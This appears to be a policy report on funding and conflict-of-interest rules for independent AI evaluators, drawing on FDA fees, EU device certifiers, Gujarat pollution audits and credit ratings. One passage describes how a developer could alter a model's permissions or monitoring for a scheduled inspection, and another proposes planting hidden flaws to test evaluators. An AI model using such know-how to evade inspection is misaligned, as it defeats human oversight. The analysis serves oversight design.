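The FDA's median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the first fees, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians. It is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, credits them for the faster reviews. The fees probably helped, because they paid for more reviewers, but the deadlines the FDA accepted at the same time probably helped too.

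The evidence on safety is more disputed. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were later more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials challenged some of the data. The same year, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained more years of life from earlier access to drugs than they could have lost to additional safety problems.

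Critics also argue that each renegotiation has increased the industry's influence. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites earlier work that linked the negotiations to wider use of fast approval routes and to weaker clinical evidence. But patients' groups have also pushed for faster approval, so the fees may not fully explain these changes.

None of these studies can separate the effect of industry's money from the effect of the deadlines. A vetting body that had to judge an AI model in 30 days would be under pressure to finish even if it were fully taxpayer-funded. If the FDA misses a deadline, the company still can't sell the drug. An AI vetting body might lack that protection. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a developer could release its model if the government's testing centre ran late.

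Pooling companies' money would also protect AI evaluators less than it protects the FDA. Many drug companies share the cost of reviews, so the agency can refuse one company's drug without risking much of its budget. If three or four developers supplied most of a vetting body's money, each could seriously damage it by opposing the next funding agreement.

Fees are only one way for industry to influence a civil servant. In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, cited Curtis Wright, the FDA examiner who approved the painkiller OxyContin and later went to work for its maker, Purdue, according to BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*. Funding the FDA with taxes instead of industry fees wouldn't have prevented Wright from taking that job.

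### How outside experts join FDA committees

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees of outside specialists. When it wants advice on a drug, a committee discusses the evidence in public and often votes on whether the agency should approve it. The FDA makes the final decision, but it usually agrees with the committee. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that 88 percent of the agency's actions between 2010 and 2021 matched the committee's vote.

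Researchers who know a disease well have often consulted for companies that make drugs for it. The FDA handles this in four steps, which GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes:

1. Before a meeting, each member fills in a confidential form listing any shares, grants, contracts and consulting work related to the topic. The form also covers the finances of a spouse and dependent children.
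2. FDA staff look for financial conflicts and for relationships that could make the member appear partial. They rely on what the member discloses and don't check it against other sources.
3. If they find a financial conflict, they either exclude the member or seek a waiver. For a waiver, the agency must judge that it needs the member's expertise more than it needs to avoid the conflict, or that the interest is too small to matter.
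4. The FDA publishes the nature and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting.

GAO examined 17 meetings about opioids and related painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations to committee members, who sat out 15 times because of conflicts. It granted one waiver, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies that the discussion could have affected. Cancer specialists either have closer ties to industry or are harder to replace. From June 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2024, members of the cancer drugs committee were excluded 57 times out of 673 invitations and received 24 waivers.

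A public waiver lets outsiders judge whether the expert's knowledge was worth the conflict. But the FDA doesn't publish the separate permissions it gives to members who only appear partial, and it gave seven of those for the painkiller meetings. In 2019 it also withdrew its ten-step public guide to deciding on conflicts, and it had not replaced the guide as of March 2026. An AI vetting body could adopt the waivers and also publish these permissions and its rules for deciding on conflicts.

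### The 2025 rule on industry employees

In April 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced that employees of companies the FDA regulates could no longer serve as official members of its committees, unless the law required it or nobody else had the expertise. In the FDA's announcement, he called their membership a "cozy relationship".

The change affected very few decisions. Industry representatives on the committees had never had a vote, and a 1997 law requires some committees to include them. Genevieve Kanter, a public policy professor who studies the committees, told BioSpace that the harder problem was the industry ties of the scientists who do vote.

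Makary wanted patients and caregivers to have a larger role instead, but many of them also have links to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked at 234 drug committee meetings between 2013 and 2022 in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. At 38 percent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the group had received money that year from the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't examine whether these representatives voted differently. AI vetting bodies that reserve seats for the public would need to ask members about their organisations' funding as well as their own finances.

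### What Pham-Kanter found in 15,739 votes

In an earlier study, published under the name Genevieve Pham-Kanter, Kanter compared the votes of 1,379 committee members with the financial interests they had reported. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

She compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of a favourable vote are the chance that a member votes for the sponsor (the company seeking approval) divided by the chance that the member doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means that members with a tie had the same odds as members without one. The table's last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that 60 percent of members without ties vote for the sponsor.

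| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Share voting for the sponsor, if 60% of untied members do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the tie had no effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for members tied only to the sponsor, but it could easily explain the result for members who also had ties to competitors.

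Someone who works for several companies may have less to lose by disappointing any one of them. Milbank's press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) adds that reviewers who owned a stake only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for the sponsor, also tended to vote more favourably. But the study can't show that the ties changed anyone's mind. A company may invite scientists onto its advisory board because they already think highly of its drug. The figure of 1.16 doesn't prove that people with several ties are impartial either, since statistical noise could hide a modest bias.

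A later review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, found mixed evidence on whether committee members' ties affect their votes. The pattern was much more consistent among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

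Pham-Kanter found that ties to a single company went with favourable votes, which is a reason to ask which companies an AI evaluator has worked for, as well as whether it has worked for any. METR examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on either one alone for access. Accenture's large business with Anthropic is closer to an exclusive tie, unless Accenture has similar deals with Anthropic's rivals. But there are so few frontier developers that an evaluator with ties to several of them could still be reluctant to criticise the industry as a whole.

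### Whether strict exclusion leaves seats empty

In 2007, Congress limited how many waivers the FDA could grant to committee members with conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that average expertise on the drug committees then fell sharply and that members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what critics of industry influence would have expected. One possible reason is that the most experienced specialists were better at spotting weaknesses in a company's evidence.

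Congress removed the limit in 2012, partly because the committees had trouble filling seats. *Conflict of Interest Reform*, from the trade publication Pink Sheet, put the vacancy rate that fiscal year as high as 24 percent. But removing the limit didn't solve the problem. The FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* reports that 28 percent of seats were empty at the end of that fiscal year, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

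Conflicts of interest explain only a small part of the more recent shortage. Of the 762 people the FDA contacted about meetings in fiscal year 2024, 49 stayed away because of potential conflicts and 264 for other reasons. That year the FDA received 168 nominations to its drug committees of people who appeared qualified and had agreed to serve after hearing the conflict rules, but it filled only 42 seats. The committees still had 80 empty seats at the end of the year.

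Slow appointments therefore seem to matter more than a lack of candidates, though the right specialist can be hard to find. The committee on obstetric, reproductive and urologic drugs had seven empty seats out of 12 and only one nominee. The figures also leave out experts who never came forward because they expected the rules to exclude them.

The FDA has recently consulted its advisory committees less often, holding 14 meetings in 2025 compared with 38 in 2024, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, an article in the health news site STAT. Richard Pazdur, a former senior drug regulator at the agency, argued that public meetings matter most when politicians might interfere with scientific decisions. An agency that stops consulting outside experts no longer has to manage their conflicts of interest, but the public loses the chance to hear those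 experts question the agency's reasoning.

### Europe's private certifiers for medical devices

In the EU, a company that wants to sell a pacemaker or a breast implant hires a notified body, usually a private company, to review the device, rather than applying to a public agency like the FDA. The notified body inspects the manufacturer's quality controls and examines the evidence on the device. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU. Manufacturers can certify most low-risk devices themselves.

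A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority in its own country. The authority checks the firm's staff, procedures and independence, then designates it to assess particular kinds of device and notifies the European Commission (hence the name). The authority supervises the firm afterwards.

A manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU that covers its type of device. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* found very large differences in how often these bodies put conditions on certificates for high-risk devices, such as limiting a device's use until better evidence arrives. A manufacturer could therefore choose the body least likely to impose conditions, although the survey didn't test whether any had done so. The FRONTIER Act would give AI developers a similar choice among licensed evaluators.

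### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled many of its breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. The fraud affected hundreds of thousands of women worldwide and left them with a higher risk of ruptures and inflammation, according to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*.

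TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP since 1997. Its inspectors announced their visits in advance, which gave PIP's employees time to hide the industrial silicone and the paperwork for it. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In 2013, a French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud.

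PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. The company replied that PIP had deceived it too. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered that PIP wasn't using the approved gel if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. It had to take the necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court ruled that whether patients could claim damages depended on each country's law.

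National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a commercial court ordered TÜV Rheinland in January 2017 to pay about €60 million to 20,000 women, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud was discovered. A lawsuit that took so long would do little to deter an AI evaluator, and it would end after the harm had happened.

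PIP paid its own certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which gave the certifier a reason not to look too hard. But the rules also required very little of TÜV Rheinland, so the fees alone may not explain why the fraud lasted so long. A public inspector with broader duties might have done better. In 2000, the FDA inspected PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States, and it warned PIP about serious manufacturing failures. That inspection concerned a different product and didn't uncover the silicone fraud. French officials, whom PIP didn't pay, also missed it for years.

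AI evaluators could be deceived in a similar way. A developer that knew the date of an inspection could change a model's permissions or monitoring for that day. This is harder to do at Anthropic, where METR's staff can look around on any working day. Evaluators who visit on a schedule would need the right to arrive unannounced and to compare what they saw with the company's own records.

### What the EU changed after PIP

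The EU began to tighten its rules in 2013 and included many of the changes in its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which became mandatory in May 2021. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety* describes its requirements for notified bodies as stricter than those of the older law. The main protections are:

- **Joint assessments.** An expert from the Commission and two from other EU countries help the national authority to examine each applicant. This makes it harder for a country to approve a weak firm because it wants the business.
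- **Unannounced audits.** A notified body must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer whose quality system it certifies at least once every five years. It must test samples of the devices or check their production.
- **Staff rotation.** A lead auditor may not normally take part in audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
- **Limits on money.** A notified body may not advise a manufacturer on a device it is assessing, and its assessors' pay may not depend on the results.
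- **Checks on its work.** The national authority must review some of the notified body's judgements about clinical evidence.

These rules address most of the weaknesses that PIP exploited, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers.

### The shortage of certifiers

All existing notified bodies had to apply again under the new regulation, and approval was slow. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* counts 46 approved bodies in May 2024, seven years after the regulation entered into force. Germany and Italy had ten each, while many countries had one or none. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for devices they had sold for years. By October 2022, they had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates.

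*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* says the queues led some manufacturers to withdraw less profitable products, and that large companies coped better than small ones. A shortage of AI evaluators could have the same effect, because OpenAI or Google could book an evaluator's staff for years while a new developer waited.

Conflict-of-interest rules were one cause of the shortage because they made it harder to find people. A firm that needs a new lead auditor every three years has to employ more auditors, and an engineer who has just helped a manufacturer develop a device can't assess it. The regulation also contributed to the shortage by demanding more clinical evidence, more specialist staff and closer monitoring of devices after sale, which all added to the work.

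The EU responded in 2023 by letting many devices with certificates from the older system stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. *Medical device regulatory challenges in the UK are affecting innovation* questions whether this and related measures solved the problem or only postponed it.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a broader reform under which certificates would no longer expire after a maximum of five years. Notified bodies would instead review them periodically, with more attention to riskier devices, and small manufacturers would pay lower fees. This would spare assessors some routine renewals, but it would also remove the fixed date for re-examining the whole case. Manufacturers would still choose their own certifiers.

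The EU's extension kept hospitals supplied, but patients had to rely for years longer on certificates from the system that had failed in the PIP case. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar result, because if strict licensing rules left the largest developers with no evaluator to hire, they would keep vetting their own models.

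## Does it matter who picks and pays the evaluator?

In Europe, medical device makers choose and pay their own certifiers, and several AI proposals would let developers do the same. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be lenient, because it could lose a client by writing a harsh report. Economists have measured this effect in pollution audits and credit ratings, where they could compare evaluators' findings with repeat measurements or later defaults.

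### When leniency pays

In a simple model, an evaluator gains by being lenient when

qV > dP

Here q is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, V is the value of future work from that client, and d is the chance that somebody detects the leniency. P is the penalty, which could include a fine, a lost licence or a damaged reputation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's future contracts are worth $5 million to an evaluator, and that an adverse report raises the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points. An honest adverse report would then cost the evaluator $1.5 million on average. If a lenient evaluator has a 5 percent chance of being caught and would lose $10 million if caught, a lenient report would cost it only $0.5 million on average.

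| Change to the rules | Expected cost of honesty (qV) | Expected cost of leniency (dP) | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Random assignment cuts q to 2% | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Checks on the evaluator's work raise d to 20% | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
| A larger penalty raises P to $40 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | No |
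| q falls to 15% | $0.75 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| d rises to 10% | $1.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| q falls to 15% and d rises to 10% | $0.75 million | $1 million | No |

The last three rows show that two modest reforms can work together when neither would be enough alone. Penalties have a practical limit, because a small evaluator can't pay $40 million. A regulator could take away its licence, but no penalty deters much if the chance of detection is close to zero.

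The model leaves out the cost of doing the evaluation. An evaluator on a low fixed fee can save money by skipping tests, even if the client has no say in who gets the next contract. The model also assumes that evaluators deliberately weigh whether to be lenient, but they may become biased towards a favourable view without noticing.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution control board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

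The board, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. A random draw put 233 of the plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

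- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said. This covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
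- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported that particles in boiler smoke were within the legal limit at 93 percent of plants, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it.

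| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' smoke readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' smoke readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where a false reading would look compliant without attracting attention. The new system greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Auditors still reported far more smoke readings in this range than the colleges did.

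Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system. This is encouraging for AI vetting because it suggests that better rules can get existing evaluators to report more honestly.

The plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports a 28 percent reduction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings.

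The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants cleaned up when an accurate report was likely to lead to a penalty. An accurate report on an AI model might change little if no official could act on it.

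### Why the experiment can't separate the parts

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they thought some would fail alone. An unchecked auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks alone would also be weak, because a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win clients.

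Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, while it stayed flat at the other plants. But the researchers introduced the bonus at all the plants under the new system at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

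Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. From 2015, the board assigned auditors at random and set their fees, but as of 2019 it had not introduced on-site back-checks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Board officials reviewed the auditors' reports instead. 3ie, which funded the experiment, suggests that the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the system but did not adopt it.

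India's national auditor, the CAG, reviewed 26 of Gujarat's audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the total amount of air pollution a plant released, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings also didn't match the board's inspections, and the public couldn't see the reports. The review can't show whether the partial reform failed, because it didn't compare these audits with earlier ones and it included power stations and refineries, while the experiment covered mostly textile plants. But it does show that random assignment and fixed fees don't guarantee careful work.

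### When borrowers began to pay for credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors originally paid rating agencies for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

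*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying S&P. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

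A conflict of interest would produce that pattern, but *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers another explanation. A contract with the issuer may give an agency information that the public doesn't have, so a higher rating may reflect better evidence. In this study, agencies' default predictions became relatively more accurate and timely after the agencies began charging issuers.

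Issuers' money could have made the agencies more generous while issuers' information made them better informed. AI evaluators face the same tradeoff, since a developer may show more to an evaluator it hires. A law could give evaluators this information without letting developers choose who receives it.

### Whether competition makes raters more careful

Supporters of licensed private evaluators often cite competition among evaluators as an advantage. The growth of Fitch, a third credit rating agency, let economists study the effects of competition when companies choose who reviews them. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it rose faster in some industries than in others.

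Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more business, and that those ratings matched bond prices less closely. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high. S&P's ratings were therefore much less useful to investors for judging the risk of default where Fitch had a high share.

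Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation because it expects large profits later, and that competition reduces those profits. In the model, competition lowers P because it makes a good reputation worth less, and it may also raise q because a dissatisfied client can leave more easily.

Later findings differ on how strong this effect is. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. A research summary from HKUST (2023), a university in Hong Kong, supports the original finding. It reports that S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose, relative to its ratings of companies in other countries, after a Japanese competitor gained official recognition in the United States.

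The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among competing licensed evaluators, so the mixed evidence on ratings is a reason for caution. Competition might work better if a public office chose the evaluator, since evaluators would then gain more from being known for accuracy than from pleasing developers.

### Ways to pay AI evaluators

Each way of paying evaluators removes some conflicts and leaves others.

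| Source of money | Conflict it removes or reduces | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment by the developer | Dependence on government or donors | The developer can reward leniency with more work |
| Compulsory industry levy | A company can't withhold payment after a bad report | Whoever approves the budget can cut it, and companies can lobby for cuts |
| Pooled fund that chooses the evaluator | The developer can't choose a lenient evaluator | Large contributors may influence the fund |
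| Philanthropy | Dependence on developers' fees | Donors may hold AI shares or favour certain conclusions |
| Public budget | Dependence on developers and donors | Politicians may want a particular result |

None of these designs removes the developer's control over access to its models, unless a law or contract also deals with that.

Direct payment can work if strong penalties and checks offset the incentive to please the client. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke the licence of an evaluator that approves weak safeguards raises the penalty (P in the model). But the chance of detection (d) would still depend on whether the government had enough skilled staff to notice a lenient report.

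The United States already uses a levy to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit public companies. Congress created the board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Public companies and brokers must pay the levy each year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves both the levy and the board's budget. The levy for 2026 was $306.0 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

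The government can cut the PCAOB's income if it dislikes an inspection, but a company can't. The board's 2026 fee was 18.4 percent lower than the year before, and its total budget was down 9.4 percent. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called the budget a significant part of his agency's oversight and compared the fee to a tax, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). For 2027 the board set a still smaller budget of $350 million, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). The cuts may have been meant only to save money, but an agency that controls a watchdog's budget could also use it to punish unwelcome work.

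The levy pays only for the overseer, and public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI levy could pay the evaluators too, but because there are few developers, each would supply a large share of the money.

Philanthropy already supports METR and some other evaluators, and public money pays for government testing centres. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers or large customers could pay. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of risk because it has to cover the losses. But it normally covers them only up to a set limit, so it has less reason to care about a catastrophe that would far exceed that limit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a single source of funding, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

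### The 2025 plan for an AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund for evaluating general-purpose AI. Leading developers might each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on such AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. Philanthropists could also contribute.

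The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so a developer could not replace one that had criticised it. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would approve evaluation methods and decide which evaluators qualified, based on criteria such as their record of testing AI systems and their own security. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

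Koivula and Tlaie recognise that money is only one source of influence. They would rotate evaluators who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference, and they would punish companies that retaliate. In the longer term, they want formal accreditation, clear legal liability for harm, and lower insurance premiums for companies with credible evaluations.

If four developers each contributed $10 million to $50 million, the fund would receive $40 million to $200 million. Even the lower figure is several times the budget of the US government's testing centre, so the fund would probably run short of qualified people before it ran short of money. The formula could also treat developers unequally. A company that rents computing power might record it as a running cost instead of capital spending, and so pay less than one that builds its own data centres.

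The plan is closer to Gujarat's new system than to its old one, but it lacks some parts of the experiment. It doesn't require the fund to assign evaluators at random, so developers would have a reason to influence the people who choose. It also doesn't call for an outside team to repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests. If Gujarat is a guide, rotation would help less than those measures, since auditors under the old system filed false reports despite a three-year limit.

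The larger weakness is that the fund would be voluntary. Companies could refuse to join or stop contributing after a bad report, and the plan doesn't specify who would punish them for retaliating. Anthropic's June framework also includes a common pool, but it would let the government block a release.

### How access can act as payment

Suppose a fund now pays the evaluator in the earlier example, so a bad report no longer threatens its income. The developer can still deny the evaluator early access to the next model. If that access is worth $2 million to the evaluator in research and reputation, and a bad report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, an honest bad report would still lose the evaluator $0.6 million on average. That is more than the $0.5 million expected penalty for leniency, so the evaluator still has an incentive to be lenient.

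To prevent this, a developer would have to accept whichever evaluator the fund assigned and provide the access the evaluation needed. Long-term agreements that cover both funding and access, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, would help if developers signed them and someone could enforce them. A law would be stronger because it could also cover developers that refused to sign.

Even a legal duty needs enforcement. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, but about three in ten plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, under both the old and new systems. Some had closed or said the rule didn't apply to them, while others accepted the risk of a penalty. Duflo and colleagues thought the worst polluters might be among the least likely to submit. A developer with a dangerous model would have a similar reason to keep evaluators away.

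### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

Gujarat's auditors measured things like the concentration of sulphur dioxide in smoke. Another team could repeat the measurement a few days later with the same equipment, and a large difference was evidence of a false report. AI evaluations often can't be checked this way. If a second team gets past a model's safeguards after the first team failed, the first team may have been lenient, or the second may have had a better idea.

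Checks would therefore raise d much less for AI evaluators than they did in Gujarat, at least on the hardest questions. Some parts of an evaluation are still easy to check. A second team could confirm that the evaluator ran the tests it described, rerun them on the same version of the model and read the transcripts for findings the report left out. The developer would have to keep that version available, along with records of its settings.

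Another approach is to test the evaluator on a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention theoretical work by the economist Rahman, in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A vetting body could have a hidden flaw planted in a test version of a model and see whether the evaluator reports it. An evaluator that didn't report the flaw might be unskilled rather than lenient, but the vetting body would want to know about either problem.

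Random assignment would also be harder. The board in Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with broadly similar skills, whereas only two or three groups may be able to inspect a developer's alignment work. With so few to draw from, the same evaluator would soon return to the same developer, and its staff might also hope for jobs there. A fund could draw at random within each specialty, so that a biosecurity group didn't inspect a monitoring system, but it would need more than one qualified group in each.

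Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where learning about a client is expensive, such as financial auditing. For AI, two or three years might be reasonable, with the fund paying throughout and the developer unable to end the assignment early.

These reforms could also help less in AI. Auditors routinely falsified readings under Gujarat's old system, while METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have published findings that developers probably disliked. An 80 percent fall in false reports from groups like these is therefore unlikely. The reforms would matter more if a law created a large market of new evaluators that depended on developers' fees. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that companies hired their own auditors in every audit market they knew of, so an AI fund would have few working examples to copy.

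## Which limits on jobs, shares and personal ties work?

A pooled fund can stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluation firm with more contracts. But the developer can still offer one of the firm's engineers a job, and the engineer may also own shares in the developer or be married to one of its managers. A vetting body therefore needs rules for individuals as well as for organisations.

US federal ethics law has an unusually full set of rules on jobs, shares and personal ties. It covers government employees, so it applies to CAISSI's staff, but not to METR's or to the private evaluators that the FRONTIER Act would license. The officials who write the regulations for those evaluators could copy much of it.

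### Selling shares

Federal employees may not work on a case that affects their own finances or the value of shares owned by their spouse or a child under 18. The ban exempts small holdings in publicly traded companies.

Selling shares removes the financial conflict completely, and an ethics office can easily verify the sale. But an engineer who joined a developer early may owe a lot of tax on the sale and will miss any later rise in the price. The government can let its employees postpone the tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but staff of private evaluators don't get this help.

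Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell. That could soon change for Anthropic's former employees, because the company applied on October 26 to offer its shares to the public (*Form S-1*, 2026). But companies usually make staff wait several months after a listing before they can sell.

Developers pay their engineers partly in shares that the engineers earn over several years, and anyone who leaves early normally loses the unvested ones. A developer could let a departing engineer keep them, but the engineer would then join the vetting body with a stake in the company and a reason to be grateful to it. Federal rules deal with such gifts by normally keeping officials out of a former employer's cases for two years if it gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 when they left for government.

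The vetting body could instead compensate recruits for the shares they give up, but replacing one engineer's $2 million in unvested shares would use a fifth of CAISSI's $10 million annual budget.

### Staying out of a case

Recusal lets a body employ people with conflicts of interest by keeping them off the cases where those conflicts arise. Federal employees should normally stay out of a case involving a company they left within the past year, or one that employs their spouse, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. Their agency can still let them take part if its need for them outweighs the doubt about their impartiality.

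Staff who can't review a former employer miss little work when their agency examines many companies. An AI vetting body might examine only four or five, so a former OpenAI engineer who couldn't work on OpenAI's models would miss a large part of the work. An engineer who still held OpenAI shares could have a conflict in the remaining cases too, because a bad result for Anthropic might raise the value of those shares.

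Recusal also has to convince outsiders. In September 2026, Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after starting at Anthropic. The Guardian reported that senior members of parliament had forced him out, while Clifford said he didn't want his new job to distract from the agency's work. ARIA doesn't vet AI models, and members of parliament would probably have objected sooner if it did.

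### Job talks and cooling-off periods

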